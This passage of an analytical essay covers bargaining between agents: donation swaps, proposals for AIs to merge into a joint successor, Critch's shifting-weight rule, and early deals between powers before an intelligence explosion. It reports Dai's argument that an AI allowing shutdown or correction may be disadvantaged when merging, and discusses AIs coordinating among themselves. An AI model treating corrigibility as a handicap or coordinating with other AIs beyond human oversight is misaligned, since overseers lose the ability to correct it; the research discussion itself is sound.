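People can already make exchanges of this kind. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes two colleagues who are each about to give $1,000 to charity, one to a charity that opposes gun control and the other to one that supports it. The two gifts would roughly cancel out. Both also approve of Oxfam, an anti-poverty charity, so each would prefer that Oxfam received the whole $2,000.

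The swap can work even if each donor thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective. Each then thinks the two opposing gifts together are equivalent to $500 for their own side. They should still swap if they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

Opposing donors who agree to a swap can check each other's receipts, or put money in escrow and forfeit it if they cheat. It is harder to establish what each would have done without the deal, which Ord calls a problem of counterfactual trust. If such swaps became common, someone could pretend to be planning a donation to get an opponent to cancel a real one. Before the 2012 American election, a website called Repledge offered to match and cancel donations to the two main parties, but it closed before making any swaps, apparently because of unresolved legal questions.

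Larger groups can gain from aims that many people share only weakly. Suppose each of 1,000 people cares 100 times as much about a dollar spent on themselves as about a dollar spent on relieving distant poverty. None of them gives anything alone. If all of them agree to give a dollar, each loses $1 and gets a result they value at $10. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* tentatively concludes that spreading power widely would create more opportunities for gains like this, as long as people can coordinate. (Forethought is a research organisation.)

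### Building a joint successor

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, proposed a more drastic form of compromise for AIs. Companies that trade with each other have to haggle, enforce contracts and cope with hidden information. If they merge, they avoid some of this but have to stop managers and staff from pursuing their own interests. Two AIs could avoid that as well by building a third AI and giving it all their information and assets. The new AI would maximise

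*w₁* × *U₁* + *w₂* × *U₂*,

where *U₁* and *U₂* are the utility functions of the original AIs and *w₁* and *w₂* are the weights they agree on. Each would have to check only once, during construction, that the new AI really had this goal. Dai thought this would be much easier than checking the code of an AI that already existed.

A joint successor would solve the commitment problem between a declining state and a rising rival. The successor would keep to the agreed division of the province because that was its own goal, and neither of the original parties would remain to fight over it. The danger would come at the handover, when a party that had secretly kept some of its forces could attack the successor.

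Dai suggested that a society of AIs might merge into one for this reason. Minds that couldn't merge might each adopt the same combined goal, with a trusted third party to check that they had. But once only two groups were left, there would be no third party.

Dai returned to the idea in 2019 in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that humans could live safely among far more capable machines if the machines kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected human property. Dai replied that AIs able to merge wouldn't need laws for this. He also pointed out that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it may be unable to merge with one that doesn't, so developers who build in this safeguard might leave their AI at a disadvantage.

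### Mergers that rational agents would refuse

In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai (2008) identified a problem with his own earlier proposal. Suppose one AI wants at least 60 per cent of the universe turned into paperclips, and another wants at least 60 per cent turned into staples. Each scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it doesn't. They can't both succeed, and both would score 0 if, for instance, they fought a destructive war or took half each.

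Say a joint successor could reach the paperclip goal with 90 per cent probability, or the staple goal with 88 per cent probability.

| What the successor does | Paperclip AI | Staple AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes paperclips | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Makes staples | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Tosses a coin to decide | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.89 |

With equal weights, the successor makes paperclips. The staple AI can foresee this, so it refuses to merge. Both AIs might agree to the coin toss, but a successor that maximises a weighted sum never prefers to toss a coin. Whatever the weights, the value of the toss lies between the values of making paperclips and making staples, so the successor is at best indifferent. Two AIs that meet the standard definition of rationality may therefore agree to merge only if their successor doesn't meet it.

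The AIs could instead toss the coin themselves and then build a successor with the winner's goal. That successor would be rational in the standard sense, but the loser would have no reason to hand over its assets, just as a country that loses a lottery for a holy site has no reason to leave. To avoid this, the successor would have to toss the coin itself after receiving the assets.

Dai's other example involves different beliefs. Two AIs find a locked safe and can pay $1 to try a combination. Each values the contents at 3 and the best other use of $1 at 2. Each is 90 per cent sure it has guessed the combination, but their guesses differ. Alone, each would try its own guess and expect 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45 per cent chance and expect only 1.35 from trying either, so it would spend the $1 elsewhere. The AIs would therefore refuse to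 build the successor.

### Letting the weights shift

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what a joint successor has to do when the parties who build it have different beliefs. It should judge each party's gains by that party's own beliefs. It should also give more weight, as time passes, to whichever party's beliefs better predicted what it observes. At any point, a party's weight is proportional to

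its starting weight × the probability it gave to what the successor has observed.

If the successor follows any other rule, both parties could expect to do better by building a different one.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates this with a robot that divides a cake between two people, here called Anna and Ben. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Anna is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Ben is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour itself.

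| Robot's policy | Anna expects | Ben expects |
|---|---|---|
| Always cut the cake in half | 20 | 20 |
| Always give Anna the whole cake | 30 | 0 |
| Give it all to Anna if red, to Ben if green | 27 | 27 |

The last policy is a bet on the cake's colour, which Anna and Ben both prefer to an equal split. A robot with fixed weights would never follow it, because the colour doesn't change what the cake is worth to either of them. Under Critch's rule, equal starting weights become 0.9 for Anna and 0.1 for Ben once the robot sees a red cake. Giving Anna the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while cutting it in half scores 20.

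The same rule would make the merger over the safe work. The successor would try both combinations and give the contents to whichever party had guessed correctly, so each would still expect 2.7.

The shift in weights could become extreme in a long-lived system. If Anna assigns a 60 per cent probability to what happens each year and Ben assigns 50 per cent, her weight grows by a fifth each year relative to his. After 20 years, the ratio of her weight to his is 38 times what it was at the start. Ben would have accepted these terms at first because he expected to be the better predictor, but by then he would want to cancel the deal. The successor must therefore be able to keep to the terms even when one of its makers objects.

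When the parties share beliefs, the weights don't change, which agrees with an older theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Critch assumes the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree, but Tomasik expects very rational agents to treat each other's opinions as evidence and move towards agreement. If he is right, this problem would be small for them, though he notes that many people reject the argument.

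### Objections to merging

Merging as Dai describes it requires utility functions that the AIs can write down and add together. Participants in a later online discussion doubted that AIs would have them, since current systems acquire their behaviour through training. Without explicit goals, merging might be no more practical for AIs than for people. Others replied that an AI that redesigns itself may adopt an explicit goal as a way to protect its values from drift and manipulation. AIs could also negotiate the design of a joint successor without a formula. Both approaches would be easier for AIs with simple goals, such as making paperclips, so the ability to merge might give an advantage to the AIs whose values are least like ours.

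Verification is also difficult. One participant compared AIs reading each other's code to people trying to cooperate by looking at each other's brain scans. Dai's hope that a new system would be easier to check than an existing one makes sense if the new system's makers can write its goal directly. If they have to train it, they face the same problem as anyone trying to understand a trained system. Testing copies of it in a sealed environment may not help much, because AIs could find such environments as hard to build as people do.

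Even with perfect verification, the parties have to agree on the weights. Critch points out that a system that serves one party and ignores the other is Pareto-efficient, so requiring efficiency isn't enough to determine the weights. In the example of the ecologists and welfarists, equal weights select the compromise of 75 and 50, which gives the ecologists the whole gain and the welfarists only what they could have expected from the race. To reach 63 and 61, the welfarists' weight would have to be about 0.55.

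If the ecologists had an 80 per cent chance of winning the race, they would refuse equal weights, which would still give them 75, because they could expect 80 from racing. Each side also has a reason to exaggerate how well it would do alone. The parties can therefore make incompatible demands about weights, just as Anna and Ben did about shares.

### Deals made before anyone knows who will win

The parties' odds of winning affect what they will accept, so the timing of a deal matters. Suppose two powers expect one of them to end up with all of some future resources, and each has an even chance. Each values a share of the resources at the square root of that share. Getting everything is worth 1 and getting nothing is worth 0, so the gamble is worth 0.5 to each. Half the resources are worth √0.5, or about 0.71, so both would prefer to agree now on an equal split.

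Once the race is over, the winner would drop from 1 to 0.71 by sharing, so it has no reason to share unless something already binds it.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this reasoning to an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement. Some deals are possible only before the outcome is known, just as nobody will sell insurance on a house after lightning has struck it. These deals are an exception to the usual advice to postpone lasting decisions until people know more. In the paper's main example, the United States and China expect one of them to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead big enough to take control of everything. The winner would have 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1, and each country values every tenfold increase equally. If each is equally likely to win, the gamble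 is worth the same to each as a guaranteed 100 units, while an equal split would give each 5,000.

The table shows how much would be left to share after each side received just enough to match its prospects in the race.

| Stronger side's chance of winning | Left to share if value is the square root | Left to share in Forethought's example |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 98% |
| 90% | 18% | 60% |
| 95% | 9.5% | 37% |
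| 99% | 2% | 9% |

If the odds are even today and tomorrow's news will shift them to 90–10 one way or the other, waiting reduces the amount left to share from 98 to 60 per cent. News can also bring uneven odds closer together, but Forethought shows that, on average, waiting still reduces the gain. The side that is ahead may want to wait if it would get the same share of the gain either way. The other side can then offer it a larger share to sign now.

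These results assume that both sides agree on the odds. Suppose each believes it has an 80 per cent chance of winning. If the value of resources is the square root of their amount, each will insist on at least 64 per cent of them, and no deal is possible. In Forethought's example, a deal remains possible unless both are more than about 92 per cent confident of winning. The case for early deals depends heavily on how much governments dislike risk, which both examples simply assume.

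Forethought describes two other kinds of early deal, mainly for individuals. One is made before the parties know how much wealth there will be. Suppose Anna and Ben will either both have 100 units or both have 10, with equal chance. Anna doesn't mind risk, while Ben values each tenfold increase equally. If he pays her 30 in the good case and she pays him 8 in the bad one, her average rises from 55 to 66. Ben also gains, because his prospects were worth as much to him as a guaranteed 31.6 units before the deal and are worth about 35.5 after it.

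In the other, the parties care about different answers to an open moral question. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that future reflection will support a theory on which Anna's resources could do 100 times as much good. Ben doesn't care whether the theory is right. Each will have 50 units of resources either way. Ben promises Anna all 50 of his units if the theory turns out to be right, and she promises him 6 of hers if it doesn't. The number of units he can expect rises from 50 to 50.4, while the good she expects to do nearly doubles. They would need a judge they both trusted. Forethought suggests a future AI that answers a question they have worded in advance.

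### Holding the winner to its promise

Forethought considers sharing agreements between major powers the most promising of these deals and the hardest to bring about. A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a shorter version of the argument, objected that stronger parties have often broken their promises. Forethought discusses several ways to keep the stronger side to its word:

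- **Balanced growth.** The two sides grow in step and retaliate against small violations. Each must be able to see what the other is doing, and neither may be able to win with a single move. The Anti-Ballistic Missile treaty limited defences against nuclear weapons partly to keep both sides vulnerable in this way.
- **Short terms.** The first deal covers only the resources that the parties might use within, say, 20 years. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 similarly allowed for a review after 30 years. But the parties may race to be the stronger one when the deal expires.
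- **Binding oneself.** Each country gives AI systems the power to damage that country if it breaks the deal. The other country has to verify that these systems would really do so.
- **A joint enforcer.** The countries build an impartial military force that AI systems control. With human commanders, capturing the force would be the obvious way to cheat. The countries might be able to design AI commanders that neither could corrupt.

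Forethought is unsure whether these would work but more hopeful than not. The last two depend on the same ability to inspect complex systems that a merger requires, and the countries would need that ability while the odds were still fairly even.

A different problem with private deals is that people may be promising wealth they don't yet have. If governments auctioned off new resources, such as rights to the energy of distant stars, the parties could put ordinary money in escrow and the winner could use it to bid. If governments gave the rights away instead, today's money might be trivial compared with the windfall. Courts in most common-law countries generally won't enforce a promise to hand over income from a contract that doesn't exist yet.

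### The danger of agreeing too soon

Forethought's main worry is that people may later see that the deal was a mistake even given what they could have known when they signed. Regret alone doesn't show this, since one party to a bet will usually regret losing it. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich. If AI had replaced most human work, people who made a similar mistake might be unable to earn their wealth back.

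Forethought suggests requiring people to show that they understand a deal before they sign it. There could also be a cap on how much anyone may promise, perhaps 10 per cent of their future claims. Another safeguard would let a later AI model cancel a deal if it judged that the original reasoning was poor. This would weaken the commitment, because whoever lost out would have a strong incentive to call the deal a mistake.

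A merger carries a more extreme form of the same danger. Critch's rule gives less weight to a party that predicts badly, but doesn't let either party change its mind about what it values. Tomasik sees a similar tension in dividing up space. Agreement would be easiest before anyone sends out probes, since a single round of negotiation across our supercluster of galaxies would take 110 million years. But agents that learn and change for billions of years might not keep the goals they started with, which could lead to new conflicts.

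LawAI's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) gives a reason for early deals to settle institutions rather than outcomes. Nobody in the nineteenth century could have planned for jobs such as operating ultrasound machines to replace coal mining, but liberal institutions coped with industrialisation and later upheavals by adapting. On this view, an early agreement about how to make and revise decisions would be safer than one that fixed who owns what. But it would provide less insurance, because a side that became dominant could use the procedure to take more.

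### Developers as the bargainers

AI developers could make some of these agreements before their systems have to. Even AIs that serve their own developers faithfully could come into conflict, because the developers may want incompatible things. Leaving the problem to the AIs is also risky, since they might fall into a commitment race. Developers may be better placed to coordinate than successors that look further ahead. One possible reason is that, in Fearon's model of standoffs, patient parties hold out longer for a better share.

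The developers could build separate, compatible systems or a single joint system. The joint system seems better for everyone else, but the developers have at least some reason to prefer separate ones, and they might not agree on either.

Critch worked on joint systems to make this choice easier. He argues that if two countries find it too hard to negotiate what a shared AI should do, each will build its own. They may then enter an arms race that leaves both less time to make their systems safe.
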